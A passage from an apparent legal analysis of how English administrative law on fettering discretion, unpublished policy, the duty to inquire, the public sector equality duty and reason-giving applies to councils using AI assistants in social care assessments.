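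A policy's wording does not settle whether it is lawful. Officials can lawfully apply a policy written in absolute terms if they are genuinely prepared to make exceptions. If they never are, applying a policy can be unlawful even when it is full of words like "normally". Capsticks' *Discretion restated* (2026), a law firm's note on the case, warns public bodies against a "computer says no" approach and against letters implying that a discretion does not apply.

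The rule does not let officials ignore legislation. A council cannot waive the eligibility test in the Care Act regulations, but it must keep an open mind about its separate power to meet needs that fall short of the test. If the council replaced the words "significant impact" with a score, a claimant could also argue that it had applied a test Parliament never set.

### How an AI assistant can narrow the choice

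Cordingley warns that officials may inadvertently fetter their discretion by treating a tool's output as determinative. The tool's design can encourage this. Suppose the assistant offers the social worker who visited the man with dementia two outcomes. "Eligible" opens a care plan, while "not eligible" closes the case and produces a letter. The menu omits the council's power to help him even if he is not eligible, and a social worker who uses it every day may forget that the power exists. If the council writes to him that it cannot offer support "as you do not meet the criteria", it repeats the Home Office's mistake in *Hippolyte*.

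A threshold score can have a similar effect. If a triage tool closes every request that scores below 60, and nobody reads a request that scores 58, the council has come close to the refusal to hear that Lord Justice Bankes condemned. The council could not easily defend its threshold by comparing it to the £25 rule, because officials in *British Oxygen* had read what the company sent them. The same problem arises where officials treat a score for a care budget as a ceiling. Sales suggests that the law on fettering may confine AI to helping with discretionary decisions, for example by raising "red flags" for a human to examine more closely. A council that uses flags this way still has to consider the cases that are not flagged.

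Some systems require officials to justify in writing any override of the default recommendation. A council may have a good reason for this, since it needs to know why similar people receive different answers, but the extra work makes it harder for a busy official to resist automation bias. Having to pick her reason from a list restricts her further. If the list offers only "new medical evidence", "factual error" and "safeguarding concern", she cannot record that a man's daughter is about to move abroad and can no longer cook for him. The Home Office's list of reasons in *Hippolyte* had the same defect.

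A council can lawfully consider cost when it chooses how to meet a need, so it could probably tell an assistant to propose the cheaper of two suitable care packages, provided the official remained free to choose the other. It could not lawfully tell the assistant to treat doubtful cases as ineligible to save money, because cost is not part of the test of significant impact. A vaguer instruction, such as one to propose "proportionate and sustainable" support, is harder to judge. It may push every draft in the same direction without anyone at the council knowing how far.

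### Standing instructions as an unpublished policy

The council or its supplier usually puts such instructions in a system prompt, a fixed text that the model receives with every case. Applicants do not normally see it, and officials may not either. A prompt that sets out how the assistant should treat a whole class of cases functions as a policy.

The leading case on secret policies is *Lumba* (2011), about foreign prisoners whom the Home Office kept in detention after their sentences while it arranged to deport them. Officials followed an unpublished policy that contradicted the published one and that Mental Health Law Online's *Lumba (WL) v SSHD [2011] UKSC 12* describes as a "near-blanket ban on release". By six to three, the Supreme Court held that the Home Office had detained two men unlawfully. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret foreign nationals detention policy was "serious abuse of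 power"* (2011) quotes the ruling in its title. The men received only £1 each, because the Home Office would have detained them under the published policy too. The judges agreed unanimously that the Home Secretary could have a policy setting out her normal practice, according to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2011).

Suppose a council's published guidance tells assessors to ignore help from relatives when deciding whether someone's needs are eligible, but the system prompt tells the assistant to leave out any need that a relative already meets. One man's daughter cooks for him, so the assistant's draft doesn't mention meals. His lawyer could argue from *Lumba* that the council published one policy and followed another. The council might answer that the prompt instructed only the assistant, and that the social worker remained free to apply the published guidance. That answer would be reasonable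 if she had noticed the omission and corrected it, but poor if she had never seen the prompt and her finding followed the draft.

A claimant has the easiest case when a prompt contradicts published policy. The law is less clear when the prompt only adds detail. In the leading judgment in *Lumba*, Lord Dyson linked the duty to publish to what people need to know to make informed representations. On that basis, an instruction to give little weight to hobbies would need to be published, because the man could then explain why his chess club mattered, but an instruction to use short paragraphs would not. In *R (A) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2021), the Supreme Court said only that "under some conditions" the holder of a discretion may have to formulate a policy and publish it. *Lumba* also concerned imprisonment, and a court may be less strict about a care assessment.

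A council that has never seen its supplier's prompt cannot tell whether the prompt matches the council's own policy. The model may also have unwritten tendencies from its training. A claimant would struggle to call these a secret policy, since nobody adopted them, and would need a different argument.

### Fixed rules, scores and language models

A fixed-rule program uses only the information it has fields for, so if it has no field for the daughter's move abroad, that fact cannot affect the result, however important it is. The program gives the same answer every time, and its designers can state the rule, so a claimant can easily show what it leaves out. The council's defence will depend on whether an official considers the facts the program cannot use.

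Much the same fettering argument applies to a scoring tool, though its weights may have been learned from past cases, which makes them harder to inspect. Sales describes automated systems as applying rigid criteria, or a single statistical model, uniformly to every case. He points out that someone may always have relevant circumstances that the algorithm was not trained for, and that the human decision-maker must not refuse to consider them.

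That description fits language models less well. A language model can process a letter from the daughter, mention her move in the draft and change the recommendation because of it. A claimant will therefore find it hard to argue that the tool had no way of using the information. But the same file can produce different drafts, because language models usually generate text by choosing among likely next words with an element of chance. If 14 out of 20 runs produce "no significant impact" and six produce the opposite, the draft that reaches the social worker depends partly on chance. The claimant would then have a better case for calling the result arbitrary than for calling it too rigid. The council could change the settings to reduce the variation, but the model might then give the wrong answer every time.

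A model may also favour common patterns because most of its training cases are ordinary. Its draft may describe an unusual fact accurately and still reach the usual conclusion. A council could test for this by taking 50 old files, adding to each a fact that ought to matter, and checking whether any recommendation changes. If none does, the tool is in effect applying a rule that nobody wrote, and an official who always follows its recommendations has fettered her discretion. Newer models may do better, but the council would have to test the one it uses.

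### Arbitrary results in *Johnson* and *Pantellerisco*

Where legislation fixes the rule, officials have no discretion to keep open, and a claimant has to challenge the rule itself. The Court of Appeal considered such a rule in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson* (2020), which concerned universal credit, a benefit that falls as earnings rise. A computer works out each award from the wages a claimant receives in a monthly assessment period, which runs from the date of the claim. Danielle Johnson received her wages on the last working day of the month, and her assessment period began on the last day of the month. When that day fell on a weekend or bank holiday, her employer paid her early, so one period contained two months' wages and another contained none.

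Her award varied between about £480 and more than £900, although her job and pay had not changed. She also lost money overall. A parent in her position could earn £192 a month before the benefit began to fall by 63p for each extra pound. She could not use that allowance in a period with no wages, which cost her about £121 each time. Someone with her dates would have lost the allowance four times in 2018, or about £484, close to the £500 a year she described.

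The government argued that the system needed clear rules and automatic calculations. One official estimated that changing the software would cost at least £7.35 million and that correcting a single case by hand would take an hour and a half. Lady Justice Rose accepted that automation saved money and that any large system would produce some hard cases. But the dates of weekends and bank holidays were predictable, the problem might affect 85,000 claimants, and it discouraged people from working even though the benefit was supposed to encourage work. She did not believe it was impossible to program the system to handle a wage that arrived a day early. The court held that no reasonable minister would have left the problem unsolved.

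In *Fatally upsetting the computer*, Meers attributes the arbitrary results to the computer system's design. The government then changed the law to let officials move the extra wage to another assessment period, according to a ministerial answer (UK Parliament, *Parliamentary Written Question*, 2020).

The Court of Appeal in *Pantellerisco v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2021) kept *Johnson* within narrow limits. Sharon Pantellerisco worked 16 hours a week as a carer for her grandmother, at £8.21 an hour. The cap on total benefits did not apply to anyone who received at least 16 hours' pay a week at that rate, or £569.23 a calendar month. But her employer paid her £525.44 every four weeks. She therefore fell about £44 short in 11 months out of 12, and lost about £490 of benefit each time, although she had worked the required hours.

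The High Court thought Ms Pantellerisco's case was even stronger than Ms Johnson's. The Court of Appeal disagreed and called the similarity "superficial". Ms Johnson's difficulty came from a quirk of bank payment dates, which ministers could correct without changing the scheme's basic design. Ms Pantellerisco's came from a deliberate choice to count the money people received in each calendar month, and both Houses of Parliament had approved the regulations. Nobody had shown the court a straightforward solution. Lord Justice Underhill said that it was for the minister to decide whether to make an exception, and that a court could not judge such schemes "by the standard of perfection".

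After these cases, a claimant who calls an automated rule irrational will need to show more than hardship. The best evidence would be an arbitrary result that the public body could predict and correct without abandoning a policy it deliberately chose. A council's scoring tool may be easier to attack than universal credit, because Parliament has never approved the tool. Where the council has a discretion, the claimant can also allege that the tool fettered it, which doesn't require proof that no reasonable council would have used the tool.

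### The case for consistency

Software may help a public body follow its own policy, which the law often requires. In *Mandalia v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2015), a student applied to study in the UK without enclosing evidence of his finances. Officials refused him, although an internal instruction required them to ask for the missing evidence first. The Supreme Court held the refusal unlawful. A simple program that reminded officials to request the documents could have prevented the mistake. In *R (A)*, the court cited *Mandalia* to show that a public body may have to follow even a policy the applicant does not know about, unless it can justify departing from it.

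A person has a weaker legal case if their only complaint is that someone else was treated better. In *Gallaher* (2018), the competition authority had repaid one company's penalty because of a mistaken assurance, and other companies wanted the same. The Supreme Court held that equal treatment was generally desirable but not a separate rule of administrative law, and that the authority did not have to repeat its mistake. The man with dementia would therefore be unlikely to win merely by showing that another social worker would have found his needs eligible.

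Sales sees growing acceptance that a consistently applied policy, with exceptions for unusual cases, makes government fairer and more predictable. He notes that an automated system can check its reasoning against every past decision, which a human official cannot do, and that software can avoid human whim if its designers deal with bias. But he quotes an older warning that an authority must not "pursue consistency at the expense of the merits of individual cases".

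A tool that applies a published policy evenly is probably safer than unaided officials where the policy is definite, as with deadlines, required documents or savings limits. Officials forget such things, and *Mandalia* shows the possible consequences. The tool is less safe for unusual cases. An experienced official may sense that the policy does not suit a particular person, whereas a tool with a gap in its design will repeat that gap in every file. Many people made this complaint about the algorithm used to standardise exam grades in 2020. This repetition also increases the legal risk, because everyone the tool has disadvantaged can make the same argument.

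For a test like "significant impact", a council may not be able to show that the tool applies its policy evenly, because no policy can fix in advance how much a lost friendship matters to a particular man. The council could still get some of the benefit of consistency if the social worker decided first and the tool then showed her similar cases in which the council had reached a different result. She might change her mind or explain why this man's case was different.

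### What makes an override real

A council accused of fettering will usually point out that its officials can override the tool. In *Hippolyte*, the Court of Appeal repeated a textbook's statement that "the proof of the fettering will be in the willingness to entertain exceptions". An override that officials never use is therefore weak evidence that the council has kept its discretion open.

The applicant first needs a way to present the unusual fact. An online form should have space for information its designers did not expect, and staff should accept a letter or telephone call from someone who cannot use the form. In a 2022 case about visa applicants who had not provided biometrics, the Home Office's barrister was prepared to concede that officials would consider such applications on their merits, although the policy required biometrics. Officials could not do this if the software blocked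 incomplete forms and staff had no way to bypass it.

The information must then reach an official who has the authority and time to act on it before the decision takes effect. She should be able to choose any lawful outcome for any relevant reason, and departing from the recommendation should not take much more effort than agreeing with it. The council could ask for a short reason either way. Its other systems must also be able to carry out her decision. If the payment software accepts only services on a fixed list, she cannot in practice arrange anything else. The evidence in *Johnson* was that the benefits department had already found a workaround for some claimants who would otherwise have been exposed to the benefit cap by the missing wages, so exceptions were possible even in a highly automated system.

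An override can also hurt the applicant. If the published policy and the tool both favour support but the official intends to refuse it, fairness may require her to let the applicant respond first. Sales makes this point about departures from a favourable policy. He also describes human decision-makers as "safety-valves", particularly in welfare and social housing, but they can do this only if people know how to reach them. A decision letter should therefore explain how to ask for an exception. The council should record each request, what was new about it and why the official agreed or refused.

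Making individual exceptions may not be enough. Lord Reid said in *British Oxygen* that an authority may sometimes have to listen to a substantial argument for changing the policy itself. A social worker can depart from a draft, but she usually cannot rewrite the system prompt. If ten families complain that the assistant ignores lost friendships, their complaints need to reach someone who can change the prompt or make the supplier change it.

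## What an authority must find out about a tool before relying on it

An official who keeps an open mind about every case can still act unlawfully if she relies on a tool that nobody at the authority has checked. The social worker who visited the man with dementia cannot do much of this checking herself, because she sees only her own cases and does not know how the supplier tested the AI assistant or how often it leaves things out. The council chose the assistant and can ask the supplier. The common law and the Equality Act 2010 both require the council to make some inquiries.

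### The duty to inquire

The common-law duty comes from *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council* (1976). Tameside had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives, and the Secretary of State had approved the scheme. After a local election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, so it had to select pupils for them before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The Secretary of State doubted that the council could finish selecting pupils in time, concluded that it was acting unreasonably, and ordered it under the Education Act 1944 to carry out the original scheme.

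The House of Lords held that the order was unlawful. As Huq explains, Lord Diplock considered whether the Secretary of State had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, and a selection procedure could be far from perfect without being unreasonable. The Secretary of State knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers.

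Later cases give authorities considerable freedom over how they inquire. *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014) concerned the reburial of Richard III in Leicester Cathedral. The claimant, which UK Human Rights Blog's *Richard III* (2014) describes as a campaigning organisation for some of the king's collateral descendants, objected to his reburial there without wide consultation, and lost. The court said that it is mainly for the authority to decide what inquiries to make and how far to pursue them. Under a form of the *Wednesbury* test of irrationality, a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible.

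In *Balajigari* (2019), an immigration case, the Court of Appeal confirmed that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information. A council can therefore do less to check a tool that reminds staff about missing signatures than to check one that suggests whether an impact is "significant".

### Whether the duty covers the tool itself

The missing information in *Tameside* was about the particular dispute. In December 2026, Huq argued that when AI materially influences a decision, the authority must also make reasonable inquiries into whether the system is suitable and reliable. How extensive those inquiries must be would depend on the statute and on how heavily officials rely on the system.

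No English court has yet ruled on this. An official needs to know a tool's general error rate before she decides whether to go back to the recording. Even if that rate is no evidence of one man's needs, it shows how far she can trust a draft about him. A council that used a freelance assessor instead would be expected to know whether the assessor was qualified.

Huq also reports that Paul Craig, whose *Administrative Law* is a leading textbook, thinks the duty should be more demanding where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Craig doubts that the *Wednesbury* test is strict enough, and suggests more searching review where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because when an authority relies heavily on a system, information about that system may become central to a rational decision.

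The existing test and Craig's approach could lead to different results for a council that had done some testing but not much. Suppose it checked 30 drafts, found nothing seriously wrong and started using the tool for everyone. Under the existing test, a claimant would have to show that no reasonable council could have stopped at 30. On Craig's approach, the court might decide for itself that 30 was too few. If the council had relied entirely on the supplier's brochure, the claimant would have a good argument under either approach.

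### How often claimants succeed

The duty to inquire can protect people in practice, even though claims that a decision was irrational have a reputation for failing. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* (Tomlinson, Meers and Somers-Joce, 2023) reports that claimants have used the duty successfully in planning, homelessness, asylum housing and tax. In *Dawes* (2021), for example, Birmingham City Council went ahead with a compulsory purchase without inspecting the inside of the property or requiring documents about who occupied it. The court held that no rational authority could have thought it knew enough. In *CP (Vietnam)* (2018), the Home Office made a final decision on whether a man was a victim of trafficking without resolving an inconsistency between an arresting officer's account and a later police email.

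These examples show that claimants can win, but not how often, because Tomlinson and colleagues searched for successful cases. Both claims succeeded because facts about one property or one person were missing. A claim about missing data across a whole system is harder to win. When the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants complained in 2021 that the Home Office had not collected enough data before setting a cut-off date for applications, the judge refused permission for the claim. She accepted that the duty applied but called the test "necessarily high".

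The objection is therefore strong where an authority has tested its tool sensibly and a claimant merely wants more testing, but weaker where the authority has done none, since comparing a few dozen drafts with the recordings is about as obvious and easy as looking inside the house in *Dawes*. Tomlinson and colleagues note that the duty does not cover information that emerges after the decision, unless the authority should already have known it. A council could rely on this if a fault emerged unexpectedly, but not if its staff had been reporting it for months.

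### Relevant and irrelevant considerations

An official who has the right information must still weigh the matters the Act requires her to consider, expressly or by implication, and disregard those it excludes. She may choose whether to consider any others.

Sales describes two ways in which a tool can lead an official into error. If she follows its output alone, she may miss something she had to consider. If she uses the output for a decision it was never meant to support, she may be relying on something irrelevant. *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector* (Oswald, 2018) describes a Durham police tool that helped custody officers choose offenders for a rehabilitation programme. A housing officer who used its score to turn down a tenant would be using it for a purpose nobody had tested. Oswald wants officials to see exactly what a tool is and is not predicting when it displays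 a result.

Drawing on Oswald, Sales lists four matters that courts should expect the official to have considered. One is whether each input has an explainable and justifiable link to the purpose of the decision. Cost, for example, has no such link to the test of significant impact. Some irrelevant inputs are harder to spot because they are proxies for something else, as a postcode can be for ethnicity. A law firm warns in Local Government Lawyer that developers may build such proxies into a system early on and so carry irrelevant factors through to the final decision.

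The official should also consider how accurate the tool is in live use, and how important the facts it lacks are. A social worker may have noticed burnt pans in a man's kitchen that nobody mentioned on the recording given to the tool. Finally, the official should consider how certain anyone can be that the inputs cause what the tool predicts. A budgeting tool might learn that people who have used few services tend to receive small budgets, but a man may have used few services because nobody offered him any.

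Oswald was writing about predictive tools, so this last point needs some adjustment for a language model that drafts a finding of "no significant impact". The facts listed in the draft may not be what produced the finding, so the social worker should ask whether those facts justify it.

### What South Wales Police had not checked

The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, also requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The Act's protected characteristics include age, disability, race and sex. Nearly everyone a council assesses for adult social care is old, disabled or both, so the duty is relevant to any tool it uses for this work.

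The leading case on how the public sector equality duty applies to software is *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020), which concerned facial recognition. South Wales Police used cameras and a program called NeoFace Watch to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Edward Bridges argued that the police had not properly considered whether the program made more mistakes with women or people from ethnic minorities. The High Court saw "an air of unreality" in this argument, since nobody had firm evidence that the program was biased. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because the duty exists to stop an authority from inadvertently overlooking such information. The police had never tried to satisfy themselves, directly or through independent verification, that the program had no unacceptable bias.

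A police officer had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 82 were correct and 208 were false. About 98% of the people in both the correct and the false alerts were "white north European", and he concluded he had seen no bias. The court rejected this because he did not know who had walked past without setting off an alert. About 205 of the false alerts involved white north Europeans and about three involved other people. If 205,000 white north Europeans and 3,000 others had passed the cameras, the false alert rate would have been one in 1,000 for both. If only 300 others had passed, their rate would have been one in 100. The police could not tell which case was closer to the truth, because the system deleted the data of everyone it did not match. The court accepted that this deletion was a safeguard, but said the program still needed testing.

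The supplier would not disclose details of its training data, which it regarded as commercially sensitive. One of its managers gave evidence that the data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities. Anil Jain, a computer scientist testifying for Mr Bridges, replied that this was not enough to rule out bias. The court did not decide who was right. It said the supplier's secrecy "may be understandable" but did not enable the police to perform their own duty, which they could not delegate. The police had also obtained the manager's evidence only in response to the claim.

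An authority can pay an expert to test a program, since the court in *Bridges* expressly mentioned independent verification, but it cannot leave the supplier to consider equality on its behalf. The court traced the duty to the inquiry into the police investigation of Stephen Lawrence's murder, after which Parliament wanted public authorities themselves to examine policies that looked neutral. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which wants developers to take more responsibility, points out that the organisations using their systems are often badly placed to identify the risks. Because the duty still falls on the public body, it should negotiate for test results and permission to run its own tests before it signs the contract.

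The police also relied on human oversight. Nobody would be stopped unless two people, including at least one police officer, had decided to act on a match. The court held that this did not satisfy the equality duty, partly because people also make mistakes when they identify faces, and partly because the complaint was that the police had not obtained information about the program. A council would therefore not satisfy the duty merely by showing that a social worker reviews every draft. It also could not put off finding out about bias by calling its use of the tool a pilot, because the court said that this may matter even more before or during a pilot.

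The duty requires only reasonable steps, and what is reasonable depends on the context. A council might argue that note-taking software is less controversial than facial recognition. It could also cite *ACN* (2026), in which the Home Office defeated a claim that the duty required it to statistically monitor the accommodation of LGBT+ asylum seekers (1COR, *David Manknell KC and Edward Waldegrave in successful defence of Equality Act*, 2026). But a council that has collected no statistics would still need another way to find out whether its tool works equally well for different people.

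### The facial recognition ruling of April 2026

The police won the next major case on facial recognition, but the ruling did not weaken this part of *Bridges*. In February 2024, the Metropolitan Police stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, near London Bridge after their system matched him to a picture of his brother. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, argued that the force's policy gave officers too much discretion over where and against whom to use the technology. In *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the High Court dismissed the claim because the policy contained criteria and safeguards clear enough to satisfy the European Convention on Human Rights.

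The claimants did not allege a breach of the equality duty. They raised the risk that the police would use the system disproportionately in areas where ethnic minorities live, but the arguments and evidence did not persuade the court that this made the policy unlawful. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) calls this a missed opportunity and reports that Mr Thompson intends to appeal. Panopticon's *AI and Policing*, a post from the barristers' chambers whose members represented the police, predicts that discrimination will be "fertile ground" for future claims. An authority should not read the ruling as a finding that facial recognition is unbiased, or as permission to leave a tool untested.

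### What to know about an AI assistant

*Tameside* and *Bridges*, read with Sales's four points, suggest that an authority should know at least the following before it lets officials rely on an AI assistant, although neither case prescribes a checklist.

- Intended use: The authority should know what the supplier designed and tested the assistant to do. A supplier may have tested a note-taking product thoroughly for transcription and never for recommendations about eligibility. If staff start using it for something new, the authority needs to test that use too.
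- Error rates on its own cases: A supplier's figures may come from clear recordings of office meetings, while social workers record conversations in kitchens with the television on. The authority should compare drafts with recordings and count false statements and omissions separately. For recommendations, the best comparison is with the findings of experienced officials who have not seen them.
- Differences between groups: Staff can change only the name, sex or ethnicity in a set of notes and see whether the draft changes. This does not require access to the supplier's training data. They should also test recordings of people with strong accents, speech difficulties or interpreters. Researchers have already looked for bias of this kind in AI summaries of care records.
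- Changes after updates: The supplier in *Bridges* released a new version of its algorithm about once a year, and the supplier of an AI assistant may replace the underlying model more often. The equality duty is a continuing one, so the authority should require notice of changes and keep a fixed set of test cases to run again each time.
- What never reaches the tool: The assistant may have no access to hospital letters held in another system, to anything said before the recording began, or to what the social worker saw. Officials need to know about these gaps so that they can fill them.

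Someone with authority over the tool should record the results, in an impact assessment or elsewhere, because the record may be used as evidence in litigation. The people who use the drafts must also be told the results. A social worker who knows that the assistant often misses what an interpreter says can replay that part of the recording.

### Sixty omissions a year

Suppose a council uses an AI assistant for 2,000 care assessments a year, and 3% of its drafts, or 60 a year, leave out something the council had to consider and that could have affected the result. If social workers correct 40 of these, 20 still go forward uncorrected. If the omission changes the finding from eligible to ineligible in a quarter of those, five people a year are wrongly refused help and may never learn why.

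The council's own records could easily mislead it, because a log of corrections would include the 40 omissions that were corrected but not the 20 that nobody noticed. Similarly, the police in *Bridges* had figures only for people who had set off an alert. To find the unnoticed omissions, somebody has to compare a sample of drafts with the full recordings and files.

The sample has to be large enough. If the true rate is 3%, a check of 50 randomly chosen drafts has about a one in five chance of finding no material omissions. A check of 300 would find nine on average, but finding nine would still be consistent with a true rate of about 1.5% to 5.5%, or roughly 30 to 110 drafts a year.

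The rate could also differ seriously between groups and still average 3%. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 assessments involve an interpreter, and the assistant makes material omissions in 12% of those and 2% of the rest. That is 24 drafts with an interpreter and 36 without, again 60 in total. A random sample of 300 would include only about 30 interpreted conversations, too few to measure their rate with any confidence, so the council should check more of them separately.

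Whether a 3% omission rate is acceptable depends partly on the rate before the council adopted the assistant. If social workers' own notes had material omissions in 4% of cases, that was 80 cases a year before review, and the comparison would help to show that adopting the assistant was rational. It would not make an individual decision lawful if the official had failed to consider something the Care Act required. Checking a sample of 300 drafts would take 150 hours at half an hour each. A council that expects the assistant to save an hour on each of 2,000 assessments would find it hard to argue that this was more than it could reasonably be required to do.

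## Giving reasons for a decision an AI assistant helped to draft

A council that has tested its AI assistant must still be able to explain its decision about a particular person. The law requires the official's own reasons. The assistant can write a page of polished reasons in seconds, but the official may never have considered the ones that appear in the letter.

### When the law requires reasons

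English law imposes no general duty on public bodies to give reasons for their decisions, but many Acts require reasons for particular decisions. For example, the Care Act requires written reasons when a council decides whether someone's needs are eligible, and the Children and Families Act requires them when a council refuses to make an EHC plan. Fairness may also require reasons where legislation does not.

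The leading case is *Doody* (1993), about prisoners serving mandatory life sentences for murder. The Home Secretary set the minimum period each had to serve as punishment without explaining why. A prisoner who knew only the facts of his crime and the length of the period could hardly tell whether the Home Secretary had made a mistake. The House of Lords held that the Home Secretary had to disclose his reasoning so that prisoners could challenge unlawful decisions effectively.

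Some value judgements need no explanation at common law. In *Institute of Dental Surgery* (1993), the High Court held that a funding body did not have to give reasons for giving a college a low research rating, largely because the rating was a matter of academic judgement. Public Law for Everyone's *Oakley v South Cambridgeshire District Council* (2017) treats this case and *Doody* as the long-standing orthodox position. If the Care Act did not require reasons, a council might argue that "significant impact" is also a matter of professional judgement. But a man told only that he is not eligible is in much the same position as the prisoners in *Doody*.

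In *Oakley*, councillors approved a football ground in the Green Belt against their planning officers' advice, and the Court of Appeal held that they had to explain why. Sales, then a judge of that court, agreed with the result but worried that duties to give reasons might deter volunteers from becoming councillors. The UK Supreme Court approved *Oakley* in *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017). In response to Sales's concern, it said that councillors already need rational grounds for their decisions, so the only question is when they have to disclose them.

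The councillors' disagreement with officers mattered in both cases because nobody could work out the councillors' reasons from a report they had rejected. Similarly, when an official rejects an AI-drafted recommendation, the draft left in the file doesn't explain her decision. A court may give less weight to a disagreement with software than to one with an experienced planning officer, but she would still be wise to record her reasons.

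### What makes reasons adequate

The usual test for adequate reasons comes from *South Bucks v Porter* (2004), which concerned a value judgement. Mrs Porter, a 62-year-old Gypsy, lived on her own land in the Green Belt without planning permission. She was seriously ill, feared permanent housing and had no other site to go to. A planning inspector let her stay because he thought these "very special circumstances" clearly outweighed the harm to the environment. The Court of Appeal wanted a much fuller analysis.

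The House of Lords thought the inspector had explained his decision adequately. Lord Brown accepted that others might have decided differently, but said there was "no mystery as to what moved the inspector". He said that reasons must be intelligible and adequate, and must show what the decision-maker concluded on the main disputed issues. They can be brief and need not mention every consideration. A court reads them straightforwardly and asks whether they leave genuine doubt about what the decision-maker decided and why. The claimant must also show that inadequate reasons have caused him substantial prejudice.

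A council therefore does not have to prove that an impact is insignificant, but it must identify the facts that persuaded it. An AI-written letter can be long and detailed and still fail to do this. It might describe the man's diagnosis, his meals, his chess club and his daughter's worries, and then say that "taking all of this into account" his needs have no significant impact. He would learn that the council had the facts, but not why they led it to refuse.

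*Dover* is an example of a serious gap in reasons. Councillors approved 521 homes in protected countryside, although their officers had recommended a limit of 365 to reduce the damage to the landscape. The councillors feared that fewer homes might make the scheme unviable, and thought that screening could minimise the harm. Their advisers had told them that the smaller scheme could be viable and that landscaping would be "largely ineffective". The minutes did not record why the councillors disagreed with this advice on either point. The Court of Appeal quashed the permission, and the Supreme Court dismissed the council's appeal.

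An AI assistant could easily write a sentence about "effective screening", but the reasons in *Dover* did not answer the evidence against it. A letter in a care case would have the same gap if it stated that a man eats well without addressing his daughter's account of the burnt pans.

### Reasons supplied after the decision

A public body that realises its decision letter is inadequate may want to give a better explanation once someone challenges the decision. The main authority on such later explanations is *Regina v Westminster City Council Ex Parte Ermakov* (1995). Mr Ermakov had moved to London from Greece and applied for emergency housing, saying that his family had suffered harassment. The council wrote to Greece for corroboration, received no reply and refused him because it was not satisfied about the harassment. After he went to court, a council officer swore that the real reason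 was that Mr Ermakov had accommodation available in Greece.

The Court of Appeal would not let the council replace one reason with another. It said that later evidence should generally provide "elucidation not fundamental alteration, confirmation not contradiction". A council may correct a typing error or clarify an ambiguous phrase, but it may add to its reasons only in exceptional cases. Local Government Lawyer's *When a decision maker gives retro reasons* presents this as fair because courts hearing judicial reviews rarely let claimants cross-examine officials, and in return hold authorities to the formal record of their decisions.

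The courts have applied this less strictly to records that are not decision letters. Oxfordshire County Council cut Luke Davey's personal budget from £1,651 to £950 a week, and he argued that the council's witness statements contradicted its records from the time. Community Care's *Lessons for social workers from Luke Davey's Care Act appeal* reports that a court may accept clarifications in witness statements that add significantly to the case records, even if they might contradict those records.

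Sales thinks that courts should in principle be more willing to accept reasons given after the decision where a public body uses an automated system. Many systems cannot explain a decision when they make it, he argues, and requiring them to do so might sacrifice the speed that justified using them. Courts already accept some later explanations when a public body gave no reasons at the time. But he thinks they should examine such explanations carefully, especially where the responsible official cannot herself explain why the system reached its result.

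This argument is strongest for a system that produces only a number, such as a risk score. It is much weaker for the social worker's assistant, which can write reasons as quickly as any other text. It is weaker still because the decision is supposed to be the social worker's own, so she can explain it without waiting for a technical investigation.

Language models also make it more dangerous to rely on reasons given after a decision. A passage in Landmark Chambers' *Ioannou v Secretary of State for Communities and Local Government* (2014) warns that a planning inspector's later statement may fit "answers to omissions" into a decision letter whose structure is already fixed. An AI assistant can do this very well. Given a refusal letter, the file and the claimant's complaint, it will write a persuasive explanation of why the complaint makes no difference. That explanation would be new text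 and no evidence of what anyone thought when the council refused.

### Whose reasons the letter gives

Suppose the assistant proposes "no significant impact" because the supplier's prompt gives little weight to hobbies. The social worker accepts the proposal because she knows that the man's daughter cooks for him every evening. The assistant also writes the letter, which tells him that he can manage his own meals. All three would be plausible reasons for refusing him, but the social worker's only reason was the daughter's cooking.

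The law requires the social worker to give her own reason in the letter. In *Doody*, the Home Secretary had to show how his own mind was working, and in *Ermakov* the council lost because its letter gave a reason that was not the real one. The social worker's actual reason was also a bad one, because assessors should disregard help from relatives when they decide whether needs are eligible. The fluent letter would have hidden this error from the man, who could have challenged it.

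The assistant's reasons matter when the official relied on its output without forming her own view on the point. If she accepts a budget of £180 a week because the tool produced it, nobody can understand her decision without knowing how the tool calculated that figure. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) describe three cases in which courts required public bodies to explain or disclose their calculations. In *Savva*, a council had to explain the tool it used to calculate care budgets. In *Ames*, the Legal Aid Agency had refused to disclose the calculator it used for its offer of a barrister's fee, and the High Court called the refusal "untenable". In *Eisai*, the body that assesses medicines for the NHS had to give a drug company a fully working copy of its cost model, despite objections about confidentiality and expense.

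Those tools were calculations that somebody could inspect or run again with different figures. Machine-learning systems are far less transparent, as *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* points out. A council could help a claimant by disclosing the system prompt and the draft, but these would not show how the model weighed a missed meal against a weekly visit from a friend. The practical solution is for the official to do that weighing herself, so that her reasons do not depend on the model's.

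A manager who accepts an AI draft does not have to write the reasons herself. In *Dover*, the court accepted that councillors who follow their officers' recommendation may not need to give further reasons, because a court will normally infer that they agreed with the officers' report. The manager could rely on the same inference. But the minister in *Carrascalao* lost despite having signed reasons, and a court would not draw the inference if a log showed that the manager approved the draft nine seconds after opening it.

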